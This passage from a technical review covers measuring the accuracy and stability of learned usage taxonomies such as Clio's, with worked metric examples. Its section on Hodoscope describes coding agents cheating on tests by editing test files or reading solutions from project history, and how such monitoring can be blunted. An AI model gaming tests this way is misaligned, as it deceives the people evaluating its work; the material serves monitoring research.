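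Sampling raises the effective minimum cluster size. If a system reads 1% of conversations and requires ten in a cluster, a behaviour must appear in about 1,000 conversations before it is likely to form a cluster. The minimum also delays new categories. Pattnayak and colleagues require ten issues, so a problem that one customer reports each day has no category until the tenth day.

These rules are used in practice and can strongly affect a taxonomy. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) used HDBSCAN to learn a taxonomy from 1,891 machine-learning papers, and tried different minimum cluster sizes. A minimum of 10 papers gave 31 clusters, while a minimum of 25 gave only 12. The 19 clusters lost would have held at least 190 papers, a tenth of the collection, yet the share of unplaced papers rose only from 47.7% to 48.8%. The algorithm must therefore have redrawn the remaining clusters as well. A minimum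 size can thus lead to absorption, in which examples of a small behaviour stay in the data but are labelled as a larger, neighbouring one.

### Replaced models

In most of these cases, something in the traffic changed first. Operators can also change the pipeline when the traffic has not changed, and they have good reasons to do so. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, mainly so that its privacy protections would keep improving. They also note that the summarizing model can miss new developments in the news, and a model that is never updated would presumably miss more of them over time.

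Anthropic has since changed its deployed pipeline for measuring how people use Claude. It explains in its June 2026 report that long agentic tasks now make up a growing part of usage and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do. In response, it replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for the output of each conversation. The report's main text does not compare each conversation's category before and after the change, so the size of the effect on categories is unknown.

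The two-category example shows how changing the embedding model can cause a jump. Suppose a new model multiplies every position by 0.8, while the stored centroids stay at 0 and 10. The security requests move from 6 to 4.8, which is below the boundary at 5. All 250 cross into "explain code" on the day of the upgrade, and "write code" loses a third of its items. The relative positions of the items have not changed, so re-learning the centroids from the new embeddings would put the requests back with "write code". The jump appears in the chart as a step that coincides with a software release.

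Real models differ by more than a uniform shrinkage. *IVF-TQ* (2026), a study of search systems, took passages from a collection of one million and embedded the same passages with different models. The cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.51 for two closely related models and 0.24 for a less closely related pair. After a model is replaced, a centroid computed with the old model is therefore a poor guide to where the new one will put the same text.

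The search system nevertheless continued to work reasonably well with the cells it had divided the old embeddings into. A search succeeds if a question and its matching passages land in the same cell, whichever cell that is, and here the new model embedded both the questions and the newly added passages. The system's success is less reassuring for a taxonomy, because each cell has a name, and an item that lands in the wrong cell gets the wrong description, however consistently it lands there.

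An operator can avoid relying on stored centroids by reclustering everything with the new embedding model, but the groups may still differ from the old ones. *ResearchStudio-Idea* ran identical text through two embedding models, kept the later steps the same, and got 31 clusters with one model and 23 with the other. The experiment did not count how many papers were grouped differently.

There is also evidence for stability. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) maps the text that different families of models produce, then repeats the mapping with a second embedding model. The dense regions stayed much the same, with one family still concentrated on science and technology and another on the liberal arts. The paper compared the maps by eye and did not score individual items. The two findings are compatible if broad regions survive a change of model but finer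 divisions between items do not. A monitor's top-level categories would then be more stable than its thousands of base clusters, but neither experiment tests this directly.

The evidence on summaries is less direct. *ResearchStudio-Idea* also compared embeddings of the papers' original descriptions with embeddings of rewrites that removed details specific to each paper's field. HDBSCAN formed 35 clusters from the original descriptions and left 35.7% of the papers unplaced. It formed 31 from the rewrites and left 47.7% unplaced. At least 12% of the papers, about 227, therefore had a cluster under the original descriptions but not under the rewrites. The silhouette scores were almost identical, at 0.586 and 0.584, so an operator who watched only that measure would have missed the change. The rewrites changed what the summaries covered, and a new summarizing model with the same instructions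 might have a smaller or larger effect.

The effect of replacing a model depends on its role in the classification decision. In RAILS, the embedding model only retrieves candidate labels and merges similar ones, and the language model chooses the label. When Oliya and colleagues tried three embedding models, average agreement with the reference labels changed by about 1 point at most. When they changed the language model, it ranged from 64.1 to 74.8. This result does not apply to Clio's base clusters, where distances between embeddings determine membership.

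These agreement scores also can't measure how many items moved. Two of the language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, averaged 69.2 and 69.1. But on one collection of scientific papers, Haiku's groups matched the reference labels for 28.3% of the items and Gemma's for 33.1%, so the two models must have sorted some of those papers differently.

Experience in production suggests that replacing an embedding model is disruptive, even where nobody has counted the items that moved between categories. Zendesk's earlier pipeline had to embed and cluster the entire ticket history again whenever the embedding model changed. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that new versions of embeddings may be incompatible with old ones and that other models that use them need retraining, so a migration can take months or quarters. Operators typically have to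 retire the old version because capacity is limited. They would then be unable to run the old model on new items to check whether a jump in a monitored measure came from the traffic or from the software.

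## How accuracy is measured without agreed categories

A learned taxonomy has no correct labels to check its assignments against, so researchers test the parts they can. Raters judge whether a summary is faithful to its conversation, whether an item belongs in its cluster, and whether the cluster's name fits its contents. Researchers also run the pipeline on artificial conversations with a known mix of topics and check whether it recovers that mix. Other measures are the share of new items that the categories cover and the number of items a reviewer reads before finding a real problem.

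A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, the name "miscellaneous requests" fits any cluster but doesn't help a reviewer understand what the cluster contains.

### Clio's validation

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio by having raters read samples of the output from each stage and by having the whole pipeline sort artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew.

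Raters compared the model's summaries of 200 conversations with the conversations themselves. Half were a random sample, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, with 93% for the random half and 98% for the flagged half. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This suits a safety team, but it could make a general report on usage somewhat overstate how much of the traffic is harmful. The raters also scored how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.84, where 1 means an identical ordering.

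The raters checked 5,904 assignments in 183 base clusters, about 32 per cluster. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. A cluster on analysing business case studies, for example, might contain a request to analyse a stock without any case study. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters built from random conversations and for 96% of those built from flagged ones, where inaccurate titles were usually too generic about the type of harm. One level up, the raters checked 1,094 assignments of clusters to parent categories and found 97% of the parents' titles accurate.

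The 3% is an average over clusters, not the share of all conversations that Clio misfiled. Suppose nine clusters of 10 conversations have no errors and a tenth cluster of 910 has 30%. The average per cluster is 3%, yet 273 of the 1,000 conversations are in the wrong place. Nothing suggests that Clio's errors were this uneven, but the average can't rule it out. The raters also judged only whether each conversation fitted its assigned cluster, not whether an overlapping cluster fitted it better.

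Raters who are inclined to approve will inflate figures like these. *Drift Inspector* tested for this by mixing 44 deliberately faulty claims with 136 real ones that a language model had extracted from research abstracts. Three annotators checked the claims without being told which were faulty, and a majority rejected each of the 44. Tamkin and colleagues report no such control.

To test Clio on artificial data, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as "financial planning and investment". A version of Claude proposed narrower topics within each category, wrote opening requests of varying length and tone in 15 languages, and continued the conversations, producing 19,476 in total, spread evenly across the languages. Clio summarized and clustered them on its own. The researchers then gave it the 20 original categories and had it assign each base cluster to the best match.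 This placed 94% of the conversations in the category they came from, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

A second set of 19,488 conversations covered 18 concerning categories, including illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Clio's accuracy on this set was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, because it hampered the pipeline and lowered the quality of the artificial conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. The 84% figure is more relevant to a safety team, but the test cannot separate errors made by the pipeline from flaws in the test data.

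In both cases the researchers supplied the top categories, so the figures don't cover the step in which a deployed system has to invent them. They also ran Clio on both sets without supplying categories, but they compared the results with the original topics by inspection and gave no accuracy figure. Most of the divisions looked sensible. Most software questions went to a category on software development and troubleshooting, and the largest category for requests about academic cheating had cheating in its name. Most book discussions were split between a category on literature and one on global issues in politics, culture and society. A significant share of the geopolitics questions went to "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct, but the category has no single meaning, so an analyst who charted it would be counting questions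 about foreign policy together with questions about broken software.

The artificial data also lacked the rare topics found in real traffic. It had some 20,000 conversations and only 20 topics, so each topic had hundreds of examples or more to form clusters from. A high score on such data is weak evidence of accuracy on behaviours that make up a fraction of a percent of traffic.

Getting the totals right is easier than placing each conversation correctly, because opposite errors cancel. If 50 coding conversations are filed under writing and 50 writing conversations are filed under coding, both totals stay the same. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of Claude's use across occupations, compared matching whole Clio clusters to job tasks with matching single conversations. At higher levels of aggregation, the two methods gave similar results for many questions, such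 as how much different occupational groups use AI. This supports using clusters to chart broad shares, but it does not show that each conversation is in the right cluster.

### Measures with and without reference labels

Reviewing thousands of assignments by hand is slow, so most studies of clustering report standard scores instead. Purity and V-measure compare the clusters with reference labels people have already given the items. The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index need no labels and use only distances between embeddings.

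Purity gives each cluster the label most common in it and counts how many items have that label. With N items in total, and n_kj items in cluster k that carry label j,

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{j}\,n_{kj}$$

V-measure combines homogeneity, which is high when each cluster holds items with one label, and completeness, which is high when all items with the same label are in one cluster. Both use entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. H(L) is the uncertainty about a randomly chosen item's label, and H(L | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the item's cluster.

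$$\text{hom}=1-\frac{H(L\mid C)}{H(L)},\qquad \text{com}=1-\frac{H(C\mid L)}{H(C)},\qquad V=\frac{2\cdot\text{hom}\cdot\text{com}}{\text{hom}+\text{com}}$$

Purity and V-measure both have a maximum of 1. For the silhouette score, let a_i be the average distance from item i to the other items in its cluster, and b_i its average distance to the items of the nearest other cluster. For the Davies-Bouldin index, let σ_j be the average distance from the items of cluster j to their centroid c_j. Then

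$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},\qquad \text{DB}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{m\neq j}\frac{\sigma_j+\sigma_m}{\lVert c_j-c_m\rVert}$$

The silhouette score measures how much closer items are, on average, to the other items in their own cluster than to those in the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters. The Davies-Bouldin index compares each cluster with the neighbour it is hardest to tell apart from, and lower values are better.

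For example, k-means divides eight conversations about code, with embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 13, into two clusters of four. The item at 0 is on average 2 away from the rest of its cluster and 11.5 away from the other cluster, so its silhouette is (11.5 − 2)/11.5, or 0.83. The average silhouette over all eight items is also 0.83. The items are on average 1 away from their centroids, and the centroids are 10 apart, so the Davies-Bouldin index is (1 + 1)/10, or 0.2. The first cluster might be about Python and the second about Java, while the analyst wants to know whether users are asking the model to explain code or to write it, with four conversations asking for each.

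| Reference labels | Purity | V-measure | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Task, split three to one in each cluster | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Task, split two to two in each cluster | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the clusters contain no information about the task, but the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin values are as good as before. Both values improve when clusters are compact, even if the clusters mean nothing to the analyst. *CALLIOPE* adds that a pipeline that clusters by embeddings can be expected to score well on measures computed from the same embeddings, since the algorithm has already grouped nearby items.

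Pattnayak and colleagues released artificial support chats that imitate Oracle's confidential ones and compared clusterings of the two. The average silhouette was 0.70 for the artificial chats and 0.72 for the real ones, and the Davies-Bouldin values were 0.48 and 0.46. These scores indicate that the two collections have similarly compact clusters. But the scores would be the same if the artificial customers had entirely different problems from the real ones, as long as their clusters were equally compact.

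Reference labels help measure a taxonomy's accuracy only if they record the distinction that matters. *CALLIOPE* gives the example of film reviews labelled by sentiment, which are of little use for judging a taxonomy of genres. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) uses the same 2,974 requests to a digital assistant for two separate tests, one with labels for 60 specific intents and the other with labels for 18 broader domains. A taxonomy that matched one set of labels perfectly could not also match the other.

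Another weakness of purity is that it rises when clusters are split. If each of the eight conversations had its own cluster, purity would be 1 for any set of labels. V-measure penalizes splitting through completeness but would still be 0.5 for the task labels. Splitting can inflate scores substantially. In Löwe and Silcock's comparison, one earlier method divided 4,156 post titles from 121 web forums into 2,764 clusters. It scored 0.69 on normalized mutual information, which is the same as V-measure with the usual averaging. When each cluster could be matched to at most one forum and each forum to at most one cluster, only 10% of the titles were correctly placed.

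None of the four measures takes the names into account. The same clusters would score the same if someone shuffled their titles.

### Testing names and coverage

Asking raters whether a title fits its cluster is a lenient test, because a vague title fits easily. A stricter test is whether someone given only the titles can work out where an item belongs. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used a test of this kind to check the labels on its clusters of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64 clusters from examples inside and just outside each one. A model then read texts that had not been used in the naming and chose one of the 64 categories for each. The model was right 56% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing. This result is not directly comparable with Clio's 99% for titles, because the data and models differ. But part of the gap probably comes from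 the difference between the tests, since a title that describes its own cluster well can describe neighbouring clusters equally well.

A low score on this test may be due to poor names or overlapping clusters. *CALLIOPE* uses two further tests to distinguish these causes. The first tests the grouping: a judge model is given five conversations from one cluster and a sixth from elsewhere, without any names, and has to identify the outsider. The second tests the names as well, by giving the judge five conversations from one cluster and the descriptions of several clusters, from which it has to pick the right one. *CALLIOPE* compares Google's new system with Urania, an embedding-based system that also gives formal privacy guarantees. The two performed about equally on finding the outsider at strict privacy settings, but Google's system did much better on matching descriptions. Groups of similar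 quality can thus have names of very different quality. Scores for taxonomies with different cluster sizes are not directly comparable, since large clusters hold more varied items, which makes the outsider harder to identify.

Coverage measures accuracy only if the system can leave items out. Löwe and Silcock have several language models draft and revise a taxonomy together, while another model in the group, the auditor, tests the draft on texts the others have not used. These texts must be new because a taxonomy tends to cover the texts it was built from. For each text, the auditor chooses the best category and rates its confidence from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit), or answers "none" if no category is defensible. The system finishes when coverage of a random sample exceeds 85%, average confidence in every category is at least 4, and a separate review finds no serious fault. It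 also finishes if further revision stops helping.

Some collections contain items that a classifier should leave unplaced. In CLINC150, another collection of assistant requests, 18.2% belong to none of the 150 categories, so a perfect classifier would cover only 81.8%. K-means, which places everything, scored 0.87 on normalized mutual information there, not far below the 0.93 of Löwe and Silcock's system. On matched accuracy, the share of items correctly placed under one-to-one matching, k-means scored 0.70 and their system 0.89. They explain that a method can spread the unplaceable items over existing categories and still score well on normalized mutual information. Matched accuracy and the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, both penalize this. An operator worried about absorption should not rely on mutual information alone.

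Some pipelines improve their results by deleting bad clusters. Before evaluation, *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) removes any cluster whose summary has no support in representative texts. Human annotators then read 500 random Bluesky posts and accepted the model's theme for about 90% of them. Deleting clusters is reasonable quality control, but a figure like this should be reported with coverage, the share of items that still have a theme.

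Raters can also judge a taxonomy as a whole. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025), three doctoral students and three language models scored taxonomies from 1 to 100 on coverage, relevance, structure, validity and adequacy. These ratings reflect the category names and the hierarchy, which purity does not measure, but they depend on what each rater expects a good taxonomy to look like.

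### How soon a reviewer finds a problem

A safety team may care less about whether every category is correct than about whether the monitor helps it find misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues evaluate their monitor, Hodoscope, on this basis. Hodoscope only ranks agent actions for a human to read, so they reject precision (the share of flagged items that are real problems) and recall (the share of real problems that the system flags). They instead measure how far down the ranking the reviewer finds the first confirmed problem.

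Hodoscope produces this order by comparing groups of runs, such as different models on the same test. It summarizes and embeds each action, places the actions on a two-dimensional map, and finds regions where one group is denser than the average of the others. The most distinctive action comes first. It then prioritizes actions that are both distinctive and far from those already listed, so that the reviewer doesn't read many similar ones.

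The researchers tried this on three collections of coding-agent runs, with more than 63,000 actions in total. Simple rules identified the clear cases of cheating, such as editing a test file or reading the solution in a project's history. On average, the first confirmed case appeared within the first four actions in every collection, compared with about 6, 29 and 91 actions in random order. The random-order figures are roughly what one would expect from how common the cheating was, at 17.3%, 3.3% and 1.1% of the group's actions. The number of actions needed therefore fell most where cheating was rarest, by a factor of about 23.

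One of the three problems was unknown before Hodoscope identified it. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the original code was still available in the project's history. After the maintainers fixed this, the score of the model that had exploited it most fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. This drop is stronger confirmation of the problem than a rater's approval.

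The measure suits a taxonomy whose boundaries are partly conventions, because the reviewer's success doesn't depend on where a category ends. However, researchers can calculate it only for problems they can already recognize, and it doesn't measure what comes after the first hit on the list. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a suitable comparison group, that a misbehaviour equally common in all groups won't stand out, and that, as with Clio, a single case may not form a cluster. On the collection with the rarest cheating, removing the comparison between groups moved the first hit from about the 4th action to the 62nd. If every new model learned the same trick, the monitor would lose much of its advantage even if its software stayed the same.

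### Every figure has a date

Each of these results describes one pipeline on data from one period. *Drift Inspector* compared its clusters of research claims with a taxonomy that other researchers had made by hand, and obtained a purity of 0.69 and a V-measure of 0.57. The comparison used 653 papers from 2020 and 2021, the only years that overlapped with the hand-made taxonomy. It left out the 16% of papers with no clustered claim; counting these as errors would lower purity to about 0.58. The share of claims that fell into no cluster rose from 31–34% in 2020–2022 to 42% in 2025. *Drift Inspector* suggests that this is because the newest ideas had had the least time to form recognizable groups. The scores for 2020 and 2021 do not show how well the clusters fit the papers of 2025.

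Repeating Clio's original test wouldn't show whether it still classifies real traffic accurately. The test uses artificial conversations on topics that Clio's developers chose in or before 2024. If the operator froze the pipeline and reran the test with the same conversations every month, the score would stay at about 94%, however much the real traffic had changed. A lower score would suggest that the software had changed.

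Checking fresh traffic is better, but one overall figure can still hide a complete failure. Suppose raters check a frozen taxonomy in January and find 94% of conversations correctly placed. By June, 2% of the traffic consists of a behaviour that did not exist in January, and the assignment rule puts all of it into categories where it doesn't belong. If q is the new behaviour's share, overall accuracy is

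$$A=(1-q)\,a_{\text{old}}+q\,a_{\text{new}}$$

Of 10,000 conversations in June, 9,800 are of familiar kinds, and the system places 94% of those, or 9,212, correctly. The other 200 are of a new kind, the only change in the conversations since January, and the system places none of them correctly. Overall accuracy is still 92.1%, less than two points below January's. If a better summarizing model has meanwhile raised accuracy on the familiar kinds to 96%, overall accuracy is 94.1%, and the failure on the new kind is not visible in that figure.

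Sampling makes the fall even harder to detect. Raters who check 500 random conversations can estimate an accuracy of 94% to within about two percentage points, so a fall of 1.9 points could easily be chance. Their sample would contain only about ten examples of the new behaviour, and a sample of 200, the number that Clio's raters used for summaries, would contain about four.

Reporting accuracy by category can expose the problem. Suppose the classifier puts all 200 new conversations in "shopping advice", which already holds 600 conversations, 564 of them correctly placed. The category's accuracy falls from 94% to 564 out of 800, or 70.5%, a drop that even a modest sample would reveal. But if the classifier spreads the new conversations evenly over 20 equal categories, each gains only ten, and accuracy in each falls to 92.1%, the same as the overall accuracy. Raters would then have to sort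 the errors by topic to find that one kind of request is misclassified every time.

The figures also have to be reported separately for each window. If the new behaviour appears only in June and the operator pools six months of equal traffic, it makes up a third of a percent of the total, and overall accuracy is 93.7%. Someone reading that average later could not tell whether the system had a small, steady error rate or a failure that began in June.

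This kind of reporting takes a lot of raters' time. To estimate an accuracy of about 94% to within five points, raters need to read roughly 87 items per category, or 1,740 items in every window for 20 categories. Doing this for thousands of base clusters is impractical, so a team would have to choose what to check, perhaps the categories that have grown fastest and those where a mistake would matter most.

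## How stability is measured, and how much categories vary on unchanged data

An operator who re-learns a taxonomy in June will usually get categories that differ from January's. The traffic may have changed, or the pipeline may have divided similar traffic differently. To tell which, the operator needs to measure how much the two taxonomies differ, and how much taxonomies differ when they are re-learned on unchanged data. Accuracy measures show neither, because two taxonomies can fit the same conversations equally well and still divide them differently.

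### Two scores for comparing taxonomies

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two taxonomies by how often they agree on pairs of items. They agree on a pair if both put the two items in the same category or both put them in different categories, regardless of what the categories are called. Even unrelated taxonomies agree on many pairs by chance. For example, two taxonomies that each divide 100 items into random halves agree on about half of the pairs. The ARI corrects for this, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

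Let n_ij be the number of items in category i of the first taxonomy and category j of the second. Let a_i and b_j be the sizes of those categories and N the total number of items. Any n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, usually written as n above 2 in brackets.

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad T=\binom{N}{2}$$

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/T}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/T}$$

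S is the number of pairs that both taxonomies put in the same category, and A and B are the numbers of pairs that each taxonomy puts in the same category. AB/T is the value of S expected by chance for categories of these sizes.

Variation of information, which *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) credits to Meilă, uses entropy, the same measure of uncertainty as in V-measure. For an old taxonomy C and a new one C′, it adds two conditional entropies:

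$$\text{VI}(C,C')=H(C'\mid C)+H(C\mid C'),\qquad H(C'\mid C)=-\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{a_i}$$

H(C′ | C) is the uncertainty that remains about an item's new category when you know its old one, and H(C | C′) is the reverse. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Identical taxonomies have a variation of information of zero. If the new taxonomy only subdivides the old one, an item's new category always determines its old category, so H(C | C′) is zero. *MCbiF* (2025) states this property for any clustering that refines another.

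Two small examples show why it helps to keep the two entropies separate. An old taxonomy divides 100 conversations into "write code" and "explain code", with 50 in each. One possible new taxonomy splits the 50 "write code" conversations evenly into "write Python" and "write JavaScript". Another keeps both old categories but moves 3 conversations from each to the other.

For the clean split, S is 1,825 (1,225 + 300 + 300), A is 2,450, B is 1,825 and T is 4,950. The chance value AB/T is 903, so the ARI is 0.75. For the crossed items, S is 2,168, A and B are both 2,450 and the chance value is 1,213, so the ARI is 0.77.

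After the clean split, an item's new category determines its old one, so the entropy of the old category given the new one is 0. In the other direction, the half of the items in "explain code" have only one possible new category, while the half in "write code" are equally likely to be in either of two, which averages to 0.5 bits. When items cross between categories, knowing an item's old or new category leaves a 3-in-50 chance that it crossed, so the entropy is 0.33 bits in each direction.

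| Measure | Clean split | 3 items cross each way |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Uncertainty about the new category, given the old | 0.50 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Uncertainty about the old category, given the new | 0.00 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Variation of information | 0.50 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Items left over by the best one-to-one match | 25% | 6% |

The two changes look equally large from the ARI alone, but they affect trend tracking very differently. The clean split, identified by the 0 in the table, is harmless because the Python and JavaScript categories together hold exactly the items of the old "write code". After the crossing, each category still has 50 items, so the counts look unchanged, but no combination of new categories restores the contents of either old one.

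The measures differ on which change is larger. The crossing is larger by variation of information, but the clean split is slightly larger by the ARI and four times as large by the minimal matching distance, shown in the last row of the table. This distance pairs each old category with at most one new one and counts the items outside the pairs. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls it the most convenient distance for theoretical work, but it is less suitable for monitoring because it penalizes every split, however tidy.

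The variation of information also depends on the number of categories. Its upper limit is the logarithm of the number of items, and *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* (2012) warns against dividing by that limit to compare data sets of different sizes. If neither taxonomy has more than k categories, the limit is twice the logarithm of k. A value of 0.65 bits is therefore about a third of the maximum with two categories, but about 3% with a thousand categories and enough items to fill them. Figures from different months are comparable only if the operator keeps the sample size and the number of categories roughly constant.

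### Comparing on the same items

Both scores need n_ij, the number of items shared by a category in one taxonomy and a category in the other. If January's taxonomy covers only January's conversations and June's covers only June's, every n_ij is zero, so these scores can't be used to compare the two taxonomies.

Von Luxburg describes two solutions. If the two samples overlap heavily, one can compare the taxonomies on the items they share. Otherwise, one can extend each taxonomy to the other sample's items. With k-means, this means assigning each new item to the nearest centroid. For other methods, one can train a classifier on the old items and use it to label the new ones, but von Luxburg warns that it isn't obvious what bias this adds. The same concern applies when a language model sorts items by reading category descriptions.

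Conversations from different months don't overlap, so a monitoring team will normally have to extend, and its choice of items can change the result. In the earlier example with numbers on a line, January's centroids were 2, 12 and 21.5, and June's were 2, 15 and 21.5. The two sets of centroids group January's eight items identically, and June's eight items identically, so the ARI is 1 on either month's data. But the upper boundary has moved from 16.75 to 18.25, and a batch with many items at 17 would give a far lower ARI. An ARI therefore measures how much two taxonomies agree on a particular mix of items. June's items are the natural choice for finding out how the change affects current reports. January's are a poor choice for studying a new behaviour, since they contain no examples of it.

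### Matching categories across windows

An overall score can also miss the loss of a whole category. Suppose 1,000 items are split into two categories of 490 and one of 20, and the new taxonomy merges the small category into a large one. The ARI is still 0.96, because a category of 490 contains 119,805 pairs and a category of 20 contains only 190. If the small category held attempts to misuse the model, a safety team would want to know that it had disappeared.

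MONIC, a 2006 framework for tracking clusters in changing data, classifies what happened to each category. In its simplest form, it uses overlap, the share of an old category's items that land in a given new category. If the largest overlap reaches a threshold, the old category has survived. If two old categories match the same new one, the new category has absorbed them. If no single overlap reaches the threshold, but several new categories each take a substantial part and together reach it, the old category has split. If none of these conditions holds, the old category has vanished. A category that continues no old one counts as new.

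Whether a category counts as split can depend on the threshold the analyst chooses. Suppose the old category "coding help" held 100 items, and the new taxonomy puts 55 of them in "write code", 30 in "debug code", and scatters the other 15. If the analyst requires each part of a split to hold at least a quarter of the items, both "write code" and "debug code" qualify.

| Overlap threshold | Verdict on "coding help" |
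|---|---|
| 50% | Survived, as "write code" |
| 60% | Split into "write code" and "debug code" |
| 90% | Vanished |

At a 90% threshold, "write code" and "debug code" would also count as new if no other old category matched them, and a report would list one category as gone and two as new. At 50%, it would list only a change of name. A threshold above 50% ensures that an old category has at most one match, but nothing in the data determines whether 60% or 90% is right. If a report gives the overlaps along with the verdicts, readers can see how close each call was.

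The overlap also measures only the share of the old category's items that land in the new one. If all 20 items of a small category land in a new category of 1,000, the overlap is 100%, so the small category can count as surviving even though it makes up only 2% of the new one. Requiring a large overlap in the other direction as well prevents this.

### What repeat runs have found

None of these measures can separate drift from ordinary variation without a baseline from unchanged data. Three recent studies ran a category-learning method more than once on the same or nearly the same collection. All three are small, and they compare the runs in different ways.

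*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* uses the pipeline closest to Clio's, which starts with more k-means clusters than it should need and then merges similar ones. The researchers applied it to five collections, which ranged from 351 shopping sessions to 1,043 database, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks. They compared two runs on each collection using a grid of the number of items shared by every pair of clusters. They judged the clusters highly stable on three of the five collections.

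The exceptions were 1,000 conversations about code and 380 about insurance underwriting. The researchers suggest that both collections can be sensibly divided in more than one way. One could sort the insurance conversations by underwriting task or by the type of business seeking insurance, and the coding conversations by kind of question or by programming language. If so, poor clustering did not cause the instability, and each run may have found a reasonable taxonomy. But a team that re-learned the categories each month could still get a taxonomy organized by task in May and another organized by business in June.

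The same study tried a simpler method on 250 items from each collection. GPT-4.1 read the items in sequence and gave each one either a label it had already used or a new label. The clusters changed with the order of the data, because the existing labels at each step depend on the earlier items. If the first coding request concerns Python, for example, the model might create the label "Python help" and then apply it to later requests that it would otherwise have labeled as debugging.

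These results favour clustering, though not decisively. The evidence is a visual comparison of two runs, so it gives operators no figure to use as a threshold, and the two methods worked on samples of different sizes. Labelling in sequence is also not always this fragile. RAILS, the Zendesk system, scored almost the same against reference labels when Oliya and colleagues shuffled its input.

Agreement with a reference, however, doesn't measure agreement between runs. Suppose the reference is again the two groups of 50, and one run moves 3 items across the boundary in each direction, while another moves 3 different items each way. Both runs have the same ARI with the reference, 0.77, but their ARI with each other is only 0.57.

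This limits what one can conclude from *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which tested two methods on software engineering material. TnT-LLM has a language model draft categories and revise them batch by batch. CLIMB, like Clio, clusters embeddings with k-means and has language models name the groups. Five language models each generated a taxonomy five times with each method, from 81 reports about inconsistent behaviour in code-analysis tools. The researchers chose this collection because it was the cheapest of their eight. Five repetitions on all eight would have cost about $2,307, which helps to explain why such evidence is scarce.

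For each model, the researchers reported the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores against a taxonomy made by human experts. On a measure of similarity in structure and wording, the gap was 5 to 22 points for TnT-LLM and 2 to 10 for CLIMB. Average scores on this measure for this collection were 52 for TnT-LLM and 59 for CLIMB. The number of categories varied by one or two between runs of TnT-LLM. With CLIMB it stayed constant for four of the five models, partly because the researchers set the number of k-means clusters in advance.

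CLIMB was not always steadier than TnT-LLM. On the score that measures how many of the experts' category names have a near equivalent in the generated taxonomy, CLIMB's gap was larger for two of the five models, including its largest gap, 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because k-means steadies the grouping, but a language model still writes the names.

Nakashima and colleagues also measured how much the assignment of items to categories varies once the taxonomy is fixed. They gave three language models the same taxonomy and items and asked each to choose a category for every item. At the most detailed level, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, depending on the method and model used to generate the taxonomy. It was 0.585 for taxonomies made by human experts, so the machine-made categories were not unusually hard to apply. Agreement tended to be lower at more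 detailed levels. In one collection with four levels, it fell from 0.47 at the top of the TnT-LLM taxonomies to 0.37 at the bottom.

Overlapping categories can cause such disagreement. In another collection, a software build had failed because it could not connect to a download server. CLIMB's taxonomy had both a "Network Dependency Failures" category and a "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness" category, and the three models disagreed about which one applied. If an operator compares two taxonomies by having a model sort the same items into each, some of the measured difference will come from the model sorting inconsistently. Sorting the items twice into one taxonomy gives an idea of how much.

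### When no names match

The most striking disagreement comes from *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which built a taxonomy of failures by agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro examined a failed run, diagnosed the cause, and reused a subtype, added one, refined a definition, split a subtype or merged several. It then used the revised taxonomy for the next case. The researchers ran this process on four random orderings of the same 144 cases, starting each time with no categories.

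A language model then compared the four taxonomies in pairs, counting two subtypes as the same only if their names matched. It found no matches in any of the six pairs. One run used codes beginning with P, OI and I, while another sorted failures under headings such as ACTION, POLICY, EVALUATOR and VISUAL.

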